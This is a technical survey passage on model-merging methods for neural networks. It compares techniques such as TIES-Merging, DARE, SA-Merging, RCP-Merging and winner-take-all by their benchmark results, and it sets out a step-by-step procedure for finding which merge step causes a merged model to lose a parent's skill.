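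Their merge, OBIM, then assigns each weight to only one parent. It goes through the parents in turn, selecting each one's highest-scoring changes among the weights not yet assigned, and rotates the order from layer to layer so that no parent always goes first.

On three Llama 2 models with 13 billion weights, OBIM averaged 45.23 over six tests, against 43.21 for TIES-Merging and 42.83 for DARE. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where it scored 68.23 on GSM8K, above the mathematics parent's 63.08. These results don't show how much of the gain came from OBIM's importance scores, because TIES-Merging also differs from OBIM in averaging changes that agree in sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that such averaging moves about 46% of the weights away from both parents' values in an example merge.

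OBIM was less good at preserving coding ability. Of the three parent models, the general instruction model did best on HumanEval, solving 30.48% of the problems against 23.78% for the code model. The merged model solved 25.61%. Wang and colleagues suspect the merge lost some of this ability because they scored the instruction model's changes on general text, not code. Any method that uses data to judge importance can lose a skill that the data leaves out.

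*Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling* (2026) uses the same kind of scoring to build agents that search with text and images.

### Scoring changes from the weights alone

A large change has little effect if the next layer's weights shrink the signal to almost nothing. Park, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Model Merging*, try to capture this without any data. They multiply the absolute weights along every path from the network's input to its output and add up the products. The derivative of this total with respect to a weight is large if the weight lies on many strong paths. Their method, SA-Merging, scores each weight by multiplying this derivative by the sum of the parents' changes to that weight. It discards the lowest-scoring 20% of each parent's remaining changes in every tensor, recomputes the scores and repeats this ten times. It then adds up the changes that are left,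 about 11% of the original number.

These are average accuracies for ViT-B/32 on the eight image tasks, as Park and colleagues and Yan and colleagues report them.

| Method | Needs besides the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nothing | 65.8% |
| Fisher merging | examples and gradients | 68.3% |
| TIES-Merging | nothing | 72.4% |
| WUDI-Merging | nothing | 85.2% |
| SA-Merging | nothing | 85.9% |
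| CALM | unlabeled images and gradients | 87.7% |
| Separate parents | | about 90.5% |

SA-Merging also kept 87.1% of the parents' scores on eight language tasks with RoBERTa, a small text model, while TIES-Merging kept 64.7%. Its lead was smaller on LoRA adapters. When Park and colleagues merged four adapters for Qwen-14B, SA-Merging averaged 56.3 and TIES-Merging 54.6, compared with 58.7 for the separate adapters.

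The reason for these gains is less certain. Park and colleagues argue that multiplying by the summed change gives a low score to a parent that disagrees with the others. But in their formula, the derivative takes its sign from the weight, not from the parent's change. A parent that raised the weight slightly and one that lowered it slightly therefore get nearly the same score. As printed, the formula seems to favor weights that the combined change moves away from zero.

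The method is also slower than TIES-Merging, taking 20 seconds against 4, and it needs a lot of graphics memory. It used 14.5 GB on eight parents with roughly 90 million weights each. If memory grows in proportion, eight parents with 7 billion weights each would need more than a terabyte. Park and colleagues acknowledge that very large models would take careful engineering.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*, propose another score that needs only the weights. They convert each row of weights into probabilities, measure the divergence between the two models' probabilities, and multiply the size of each change by this divergence. For small changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the row. The score therefore still depends on the size of each change, but it favors weights in rows that changed a lot.

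Lin and colleagues use the score to copy 5 to 15% of one parent's weights per layer into the other parent, without averaging. On language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, task arithmetic, DARE and TIES-Merging often produced repetitive text, in some cases nearly every time. Lin and colleagues' merges did so less than 1.6% of the time. But a merge that leaves 85 to 95% of a working model unchanged should be stable, so the result is weak evidence that the score picks the right weights.

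### Protecting a reasoning model from the other parent

In *RCP-Merging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Fisher information to limit how much one parent model can affect another. They wanted to merge a medical model with a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. They suspected that large weight changes from the medical model overwrite smaller ones that the reasoning depends on.

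RCP-Merging treats the parents unequally. It adds the reasoning model's task vector to the base model in full, then decides weight by weight which medical changes to add on top. For each weight, it estimates how much the medical model's performance depends on it, using gradients on medical examples. It sets this against a penalty equal to

½ × Fisher value on reasoning examples × (medical weight − reasoning weight)²

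This is the harm from the load-bearing example, with the reasoning model as A and the medical model as B. RCP-Merging adds the medical change if its benefit is larger than the penalty on most of the medical examples.

All the models in the table come from Qwen2.5-7B, which averages 32.0 without fine-tuning. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the next two columns are medical tests.

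| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | PubMedQA | MedQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical parent | 0.0 | 2.2 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 40.9 |
| Reasoning parent | 56.7 | 29.8 | 38.0 | 30.2 | 51.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.0 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 39.3 | 25.0 |
| TIES-Merging | 0.0 | 1.3 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 19.2 |
| RCP-Merging | 33.3 | 18.4 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 49.4 |

RCP-Merging kept all of the medical skill and more than half of the reasoning parent's scores on the two hardest reasoning tests. The merged model is still slightly worse on average than the reasoning parent, so it is worth making only for someone who needs the medical answers.

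RCP-Merging's lead over TIES-Merging is so large because the older merges broke down. A GPT-4 judge classed 82.3% of the TIES merge's outputs as gibberish, against 14.3% for RCP-Merging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding one parent's weight changes in full instead of treating both parents alike. A useful control would add the full reasoning vector and a small fraction of the medical one, without selecting individual weights.

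Yang and colleagues removed each part of the selection separately in a merge that, judging by its scores, was based on Llama 3.1 8B. The full method averaged 68.3. The average fell to 41.4 without the penalty and to 48.7 without the medical benefit term, both below the 50.9 of TIES-Merging.

*Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies Fisher scores to whole layers, using them to set each layer's merging coefficient without task data. Combined with TIES-Merging and self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, the method scored higher on AIME 2024 than methods that use such data.

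### Evidence for keeping the largest changes whole

The best evidence for judging importance by size comes from Mou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging for Medical LVLMs*. They trained LoRA adapters for eight kinds of medical image, such as X-rays and ultrasound, on two small models that answer questions about pictures. They then split each adapter's entries into a few large ones and the rest, and multiplied each group by factors between 0 and 3. Scaling the large entries up or down severely damaged accuracy, while scaling the rest changed almost nothing, even at a factor of 0, which amounts to trimming them.

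This agrees with the sign-flip test of Yadav and colleagues, which also used adapters and tested each one alone on its own task. Mou and colleagues then tested the idea in a merge. Their method, winner-take-all, compares the parents' entries at each position and copies the largest one unchanged. Before the comparison, it subtracts each parent's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a parent with larger entries throughout isn't chosen at every position.

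| Method | Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | InternVL2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 97.88 | 99.43 |
| Task arithmetic | 75.08 | 65.94 |
| TIES-Merging | 86.91 | 79.21 |
| Best competing method | 89.81 | 82.91 |
| Winner-take-all | 90.88 | 84.64 |

Copying the second-largest entry at each position instead of the largest lowered the Qwen score from 90.88 to 75.76, so choosing the largest mattered. Putting the parents on a common scale also helped, raising the InternVL2 score from 82.89 to 84.64. These scores are averages, and on ultrasound the merged InternVL2 scored 62.15, far below the separate adapter's 99.95.

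*Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) reports a similar result for adapters trained on one task after another, where keeping the larger entry at each position beat averaging. The method also adds a training loss term that keeps the adapters' values stable, which probably makes their sizes easier to compare.

These results fit the curvature formula, in which undoing a large change raises the loss substantially unless the curvature is low. They may not extend to full fine-tuning, because each entry in an adapter's two small matrices affects a whole row or column of weights and so matters far more than a single weight. One of the matrices also usually starts at random values, so the size of an entry there partly reflects its starting value.

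It may also matter whether the parent models share an origin. Mou and colleagues' adapters were all produced with the same recipe. Hitit and colleagues suspect that when unrelated public models are merged, the large entries that TIES-Merging keeps are mostly high-variance weights that encode no shared skill.

Winner-take-all and OBIM choose changes by different criteria, but both take each value from a single parent and both beat TIES-Merging. Some of their advantage may come from never averaging two large changes with the same sign, whichever criterion they use.

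### Choosing by what is available

When only the weight files are available, winner-take-all is a sensible first choice for LoRA adapters trained with the same recipe. It has no settings to tune and took 0.21 seconds on the Qwen adapters. SA-Merging and WUDI-Merging have the best scores for small, fully fine-tuned models. For large language models, size remains the practical criterion, and ranking within each tensor avoids comparing layers whose weights differ in sensitivity. The PACT filter can run before the merge to protect weights that a parent model needs to keep near their base values. Shi and colleagues report gains from it on image and language tests.

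Running a few unlabeled examples through each parent shows how strong the inputs to each weight are, and multiplying the changes by these strengths corrects some of the errors that come from judging by size alone. The examples should cover every skill the merged model has to keep, including skills that a parent has outside its specialty. CALM, which learns a mask, did better on image tasks, but its main version took 71 minutes for models with about 90 million weights and relies on the parents' class predictions as labels.

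**Labeled examples** make it possible to compute gradients, and from them the Fisher values that show which weights one parent needs to keep close to their original values. The parent with the most fragile skill should get this protection, as the reasoning model did in RCP-Merging. For a model with 7 billion weights, the weights and gradients alone take about 28 GB in a 16-bit format. The same examples can also be used to tune λ and the density of a simpler merge. Yang et al. and Lin et al. ran the older methods at recommended or standard settings, so a tuned TIES merge or plain average should be tested as the baseline before anyone computes gradients.

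Developers who fine-tune the parent models themselves can use less compute by saving Adam's squared-gradient averages, or just their row and column totals, when training ends.

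## Testing a merged model for lost capabilities

No rule for choosing weight changes guarantees that a merged model keeps every parent's skills, and a good score on one test can hide the loss of another skill. Yu and colleagues merged 13-billion-weight models to test DARE, and their merges are a clear example. The parents, all fine-tuned from Llama 2, were WizardLM for instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and a code model. AlpacaEval tests instruction following, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test code.

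| Model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 67.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 36.59 | 34.00 |
| WizardMath | – | 64.22 | 14.02 | – | – |
| Code model | – | – | – | 23.78 | 27.60 |
| Instructions + math, task arithmetic | 67.04 | 66.34 | 13.40 | 28.66 | 30.60 |
| Instructions + math, TIES | 68.63 | 15.77 | 2.04 | 37.80 | 35.60 |
| Instructions + math, DARE with TIES | 68.70 | 36.16 | 4.56 | 36.59 | 37.00 |
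| Instructions + code, task arithmetic | 68.07 | – | – | 31.70 | 32.40 |
| Instructions + code, TIES | 63.63 | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instructions + code, DARE with TIES | 67.15 | – | – | 18.29 | 26.40 |
| Math + code, task arithmetic | – | 64.67 | 13.98 | 8.54 | 8.60 |
| Math + code, TIES | – | 63.23 | 13.56 | 9.76 | 22.40 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 69.03 | 58.45 | 9.88 | 18.29 | 29.80 |
| All three, TIES | 65.91 | 62.55 | 9.54 | 21.95 | 30.40 |
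| All three, DARE with TIES | 72.50 | 58.00 | 9.20 | 29.27 | 31.40 |

The TIES merge of the instruction and math models scored 68.63 on AlpacaEval, slightly above WizardLM, the instruction model. That test alone would have missed the loss of math ability. The merged model scored 15.77 on GSM8K, compared with 64.22 for the math model and 66.34 for a task arithmetic merge of the same two models. The TIES merge of the instruction and code models kept 95% of WizardLM's AlpacaEval score and solved no problems on either code test, although WizardLM alone solves about a third of them.

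Yu and colleagues suspect that the trim caused the math loss, but they didn't run the steps of the merge separately. Their table suggests that the trim wasn't the only cause. Replacing it with random dropping raised GSM8K only to 36.16. Their trims were also mild, keeping 50 to 90% of the changes, and the TIES merge of the math and code models still scored 63.23. The failed merge looks like WizardLM, with its code and instruction skills and little of the math, which points to the steps after the trim, where the two parents' changes compete. However, competition between parents doesn't easily explain why adding the code model as a third parent brought GSM8K back to 62.55. Yu and colleagues also chose the density and λ separately for each merge, so the good and bad merges may differ in more than their parents.

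The two zeros on code probably don't come from lost programming ability, because a model that had become worse at programming would still solve a few easy problems. The scoring program may have been unable to read the answers. The chatty replies of Deep and colleagues' TIES merge caused a similar problem. Reading twenty of the outputs would usually show whether the scoring program failed to read them.

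### A test procedure

These steps would have caught both failures:

1. Score the base model and every parent on every task the merged model has to do, with the prompts it will receive in use.
2. Score a plain average of the parents on the same tasks.
3. Score the merged model on all of them.
4. Divide each of its scores by the best parent's score on that task.
5. Report the lowest of these shares next to their mean.

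Song and Zheng call the share in step 4 a retention ratio. For the TIES merge of the instruction and math models, the ratios are 102% on AlpacaEval, 25% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH, with a mean of 47%. Song and Zheng also describe the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n ratios), which is lowered more by a single bad result and is 33% here. Only the separate ratios show which skill is missing.

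Step 1 covers every parent on every task because a specialist isn't always the best parent at its own subject. The task arithmetic merge of the code model and WizardLM, the instruction model, solved 31.70% of HumanEval, which is 133% of the code model's score but only 87% of WizardLM's.

The base model's score shows how much of a ratio comes from fine-tuning. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five specialists based on Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion weights. The TIES merge scored 54.9 on GSM8K, which is 70% of the math specialist's 78.0 and sounds like a partial success. But the base model scored 61.6 with no fine-tuning. A stricter measure is the share of the parent's gain:

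share of gain kept = (merged − base) / (parent − base)

The share of the specialist's gain over the base model that the merge kept is (54.9 − 61.6) / (78.0 − 61.6), or −41%. The merge lost all of that gain and some of what the base model could already do. This measure becomes unstable when the specialist is barely better than the base model, and the difference in points is then clearer.

A merge can also lose skills that none of the parents specialized in. *MergeBench* therefore includes tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation. A plain average of five specialists based on Gemma-2-9B kept 89.4% of the specialists' performance but only 79.5% of the base model's scores on these general tests.

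Small tests make small losses hard to detect. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 95% interval around a score of 30% is about ±7 points. GSM8K has about 1,320 questions, and the interval around a score of 64% is about ±2.6 points. The questions used to choose λ and the density should differ from those in the final test. *MergeBench* tunes on separate, related tasks. For example, it tunes on CoNaLa, a set of short programming questions, before testing on HumanEval and MBPP.

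### Damage from the method or from the parents

The plain average in step 2 helps show whether a skill was lost because of the merging method or because of an incompatibility between the parent models. If the plain average keeps a skill that the TIES merge loses, the method is at fault. If both lose it, another method may not help.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight specialists from the same base model, each trained on one short language task. These are some of their accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

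| Task | Parent | Plain average | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI: does a sentence with a pronoun filled in follow? | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 |

TIES-Merging lost accuracy on CoLA and QNLI that the plain average mostly kept. Both merges failed on QQP and WNLI. Across all eight tasks, the plain average lost a mean of 17.4% of the parents' accuracy, with a loss of 75% on the worst task.

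Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends mainly on the tasks. In their statistical tests, the task had a very strong effect on how much was lost, while the merging method had no significant effect. They also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters based on Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% on every task.

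Some of this incompatibility may be shallow. All five methods tested scored exactly 63.2 on QQP at this model size. About 63% of the question pairs in that test are not duplicates, so the merged models were probably answering "not duplicate" every time. If so, the plain average has a retention ratio of 72% despite having no skill at the task.

The WNLI scores are far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which suggests the merged models had the answers backwards. In the public data files, the label 1 means "follows" in WNLI and "does not follow" in QNLI. If the parents learned to answer with these numbers, a merged model that adopted the QNLI convention would get most WNLI questions wrong. Retraining one parent with matching labels would fix this, but changing the merging arithmetic would not.

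To find out which parents don't fit together, Song and Zheng describe merging them in pairs and measuring how much performance each task loses with each partner, which takes 28 merges for eight parents. Cao and colleagues propose a check that needs less compute, running five examples from each task through every parent and comparing the signals in the last layer. In 28 pairwise merges of Qwen2.5-3B models, the distance between these signals was significantly related to the performance loss for four of the five merging methods, all except DARE. None of their four measures of conflict between the weights was significantly related to the loss.

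In one group of eight adapters, the most distant parent lost 70.8%. Replacing it with better-matched adapters cut the group's worst loss to 17.8% in one version and 19.1% in another. Removing the worst-hit task lowers the worst loss almost by definition, but the check identifies that task before the merge. It is best to leave an incompatible parent out of the merge and run it separately.

### Finding the step that loses the skill

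If the plain average works and the TIES merge doesn't, the next job is to find the step that causes the loss. Run the recipe one step at a time on the parent whose skill has disappeared, add each result to the base model, and run that parent's tests. For parent A in the running example, at a density of 40%, the steps give these changes:

| After this step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Distance from A |
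|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.0 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Trim A alone | +4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| Remove A's changes that lost the election | +4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Add B's changes and average | +4.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | +3.5 | 7.4 |
| Scale by λ = 0.5 | +2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.75 | 5.7 |

The distance shows how far each step moves the model from A, but only the tests show how much skill goes with it.

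Before the first step, it helps to pass A through the merging program with no trim and λ = 1. The result should score the same as A. If it doesn't, the problem is in the files or settings, such as the tokenizer, the prompt template or rounding to 16 bits.

#### Trimming one parent alone

If a skill gets worse after the trim, it depends on many small changes. The first remedy is to keep a larger share of the changes (a higher density). *MergeBench* found that for larger models, selecting weights by size worked well only when it kept more than 10% of them, although the recommended range for the method it tested is 5 to 10%. If a higher density doesn't help and most of the changes are smaller than 0.002, random dropping with DARE's rescaling is worth trying, but applying that rescaling after a trim by size is not.

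#### Adding the sign election

This step computes the elected signs from all the parents but keeps only A's surviving changes that match them. In the example, A loses its −3.0 on weight 5. If A passes the trim test but fails this one, it needed changes that another parent's opposing changes outweighed. The norms of the task vectors usually show why, as in the Gemma merge, where the refusing model had the larger change in almost three-quarters of the conflicts.

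Shrinking the longer vector or giving A more weight in the election can fix an imbalance, as long as the shrunken parent still passes its own tests. If the norms are similar and A still fails, skipping the election or returning contested weights to their base values may help.

#### Adding the other parents and averaging

This step can harm A in two ways, by shrinking A's changes and by adding B's. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) separates the two effects for pairs of adapters. Scaling an adapter down on its own consistently raised its loss, so averaging did harm even without interference from the other adapter. The harm from plain averaging also grew with the number of adapters.

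The effects can be told apart by multiplying A's changes by the factor the averaging applies to them (½ in a plain average of two parents) and testing the result without B. If the score falls, the problem is dilution, and the remedy is the disjoint mean or a larger λ, after checking that the program doesn't divide by the total number of parents.

If A still works after its changes are reduced and fails only when B's changes are added, B is interfering. Lowering B's density removes some of its changes. Protecting A's most sensitive weights is more precise but requires computing gradients. If neither helps, the two models may have to stay separate.

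#### Scaling the result

Finally, vary λ and plot each parent's score separately. Four patterns are common:

| As λ falls | Likely meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every parent's score rises | The merged vector is too long | Lower λ, starting from a typical parent's norm divided by the merged norm |
| Every parent's score falls | The skills are diluted | Raise λ |
| One rises and another falls | The parents are unbalanced | Rescale or reweight the parents separately |
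| No value gives a good score | An earlier step removed the skill | Go back to that step |

With two parents, the whole diagnosis takes about a dozen test runs. Most of the early runs need only one parent's tasks.

A step can pass this sequence of tests and still contribute to the failure, because A may need its small changes only after B has overwritten some of the large ones. Removing one step at a time from the complete merge reveals this interaction. If the merge improves without the trim, even though A passed when only the trim was applied, the trim and a later step together cause the failure.

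### How the methods compare in wider tests

Hitit and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of merging methods on current public language models. They tested six methods, but not DARE, on the same four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and twelve fine-tuned versions of each as in their norm sweeps. For each base model, they merged 15 random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, and then all twelve. The table gives the average change from the base model's accuracy on the 16 general benchmarks, in points.

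| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 8 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (averaged) | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES-Merging | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Their task arithmetic divides by the number of parents and sets λ to 1, so it is a plain average. Model Stock moves the average closer to the base model, and TSV-Merge and Iso-C modify the main directions of each weight matrix. The sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions of another method's merge. With twelve parents, it improved the result of plain averaging only from +1.02 to +1.07.

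Of the five methods, only plain averaging clearly improved with more parents. With four or more, it beat the best single parent on average for three of the four base models. It never did so for the 8-billion-weight Llama, because one of the parents there was unusually strong.

TIES-Merging stayed near the base model, partly because of its low λ of 0.1. Its accuracy was highest when the density was very low or very high. Hitit and colleagues chose a density of 10% because TIES-Merging at nearly full density behaves much like averaging.

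These results apply to improving a general model by merging whatever fine-tuned versions exist, not to keeping specialist skills. The models also received the questions without the chat format many of them were trained on.

In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged three math models with three medical ones. The six-way merge did about as well on math as the math-only merge, and about as well on medicine as the medical-only merge. They compared it with those smaller merges, not with the parent models, so the test can't detect skills the three-way merges had already lost.

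*MergeBench* measures specialist skills directly and includes DARE. It fine-tunes eight base models, each with 2 to 9 billion weights, for each of five skills: instructions, mathematics, code, languages and safety. The table shows what share of the specialists' scores and of the base models' general scores each merge kept on average.

| Method | Specialists' scores kept | General scores kept | Settings to try |
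|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.1% | 91.0% | none |
| DARE | 83.1% | 87.1% | 30 |
| TIES-Merging | 84.8% | 91.7% | 30 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2% | 88.3% | 10 |
| Dataless Localize-and-Stitch | 89.1% | 89.8% | 5 |

After 30 trial merges, DARE did no better than plain averaging on the specialist skills and did worse on the general ones. TIES-Merging beat task arithmetic on three of the eight base models and kept more of the general abilities, but its advantage over plain averaging was small on both measures.

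Dataless Localize-and-Stitch keeps each parent's largest changes and averages them where they overlap. It is close to TIES-Merging without the sign election or λ, yet it kept 4.3 points more of the specialists' scores. This result supports choosing changes by size but does not support the sign election. *MergeBench* tuned on related tasks, which may have led to poor values of λ for TIES-Merging. That would explain part of the gap.

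A merged model can also lose a skill while its average score stays high. Task arithmetic on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B kept an average of 104.6% of the specialists' scores, which doesn't rule out a score well below the parent's on one skill.

### How long to train the parents

People usually stop fine-tuning at the validation optimum, where the loss on held-out examples is lowest. Kozodoi and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, asked whether this is also the best point for merging. They trained LoRA adapters for the same five skills on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. For each adapter they saved eight checkpoints, at between 0.25 and 5 times the number of steps needed to reach the optimum.

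The best amount of training for the parents depended on the merging method. Plain averaging worked best with undertrained parents, and lost 14 to 23 points on average when the parents were trained for five times the optimum. TIES-Merging did best with parents trained for 1.5 to 3 times the optimum on the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times on the largest, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points. DARE with TIES also preferred overtrained parents, though less strongly. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that overtraining adds noise that trimming and sign election filter out but averaging does not.

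They recommend training past the optimum when using TIES-Merging or DARE with TIES, and state that this gives the best merged models at every size. Their scores don't support the second part. The table gives average accuracy on math, code, instructions and languages:

| Method | 0.8B, at optimum | 0.8B, best | 2B, at optimum | 2B, best | 4B, at optimum | 4B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 28.7 | 30.9 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
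| TIES-Merging | 28.6 | 31.1 | 36.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| DARE with TIES | 28.1 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 51.5 | 55.1 |

Task arithmetic clearly outperformed TIES-Merging on the two larger models, even when the parents were trained for the length that suited TIES-Merging best. But task arithmetic had the advantage of a tuned λ, while TIES-Merging ran at a fixed density of 50%.

The "best" columns also overstate any single merge's performance. Each averages the best scores for the four capabilities, which often come from parents trained for different lengths. For TIES-Merging on the largest model, math and code scores peaked when the parents were trained for three times the optimal length, and instruction and language scores peaked at five times.

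A separate safety test measured the share of harmful requests that the merged model refused. At the largest model size, models merged with TIES-Merging refused 53.5% with parents at the optimum and 68.5% with parents at three times the optimum, while models merged by plain averaging never refused more than 25.5%. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the recipe that improves accuracy also strengthens safety. But for the 2-billion-weight model, the refusal rate with TIES-Merging fell from 36.0% at the optimum to 16.5% at three times the optimum, where its math, code and instruction scores were highest.

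Kozodoi and colleagues used one model family, one adapter recipe and a constant learning rate, which may exaggerate overtraining. They also cite an earlier study by Horoi and colleagues, who found that TIES-Merging and DARE got worse with overtrained parents in smaller image and text models. Developers who train their own parents can save a few checkpoints on either side of the optimum, merge each set, and run all the tests, including those for refusals, on every merge.
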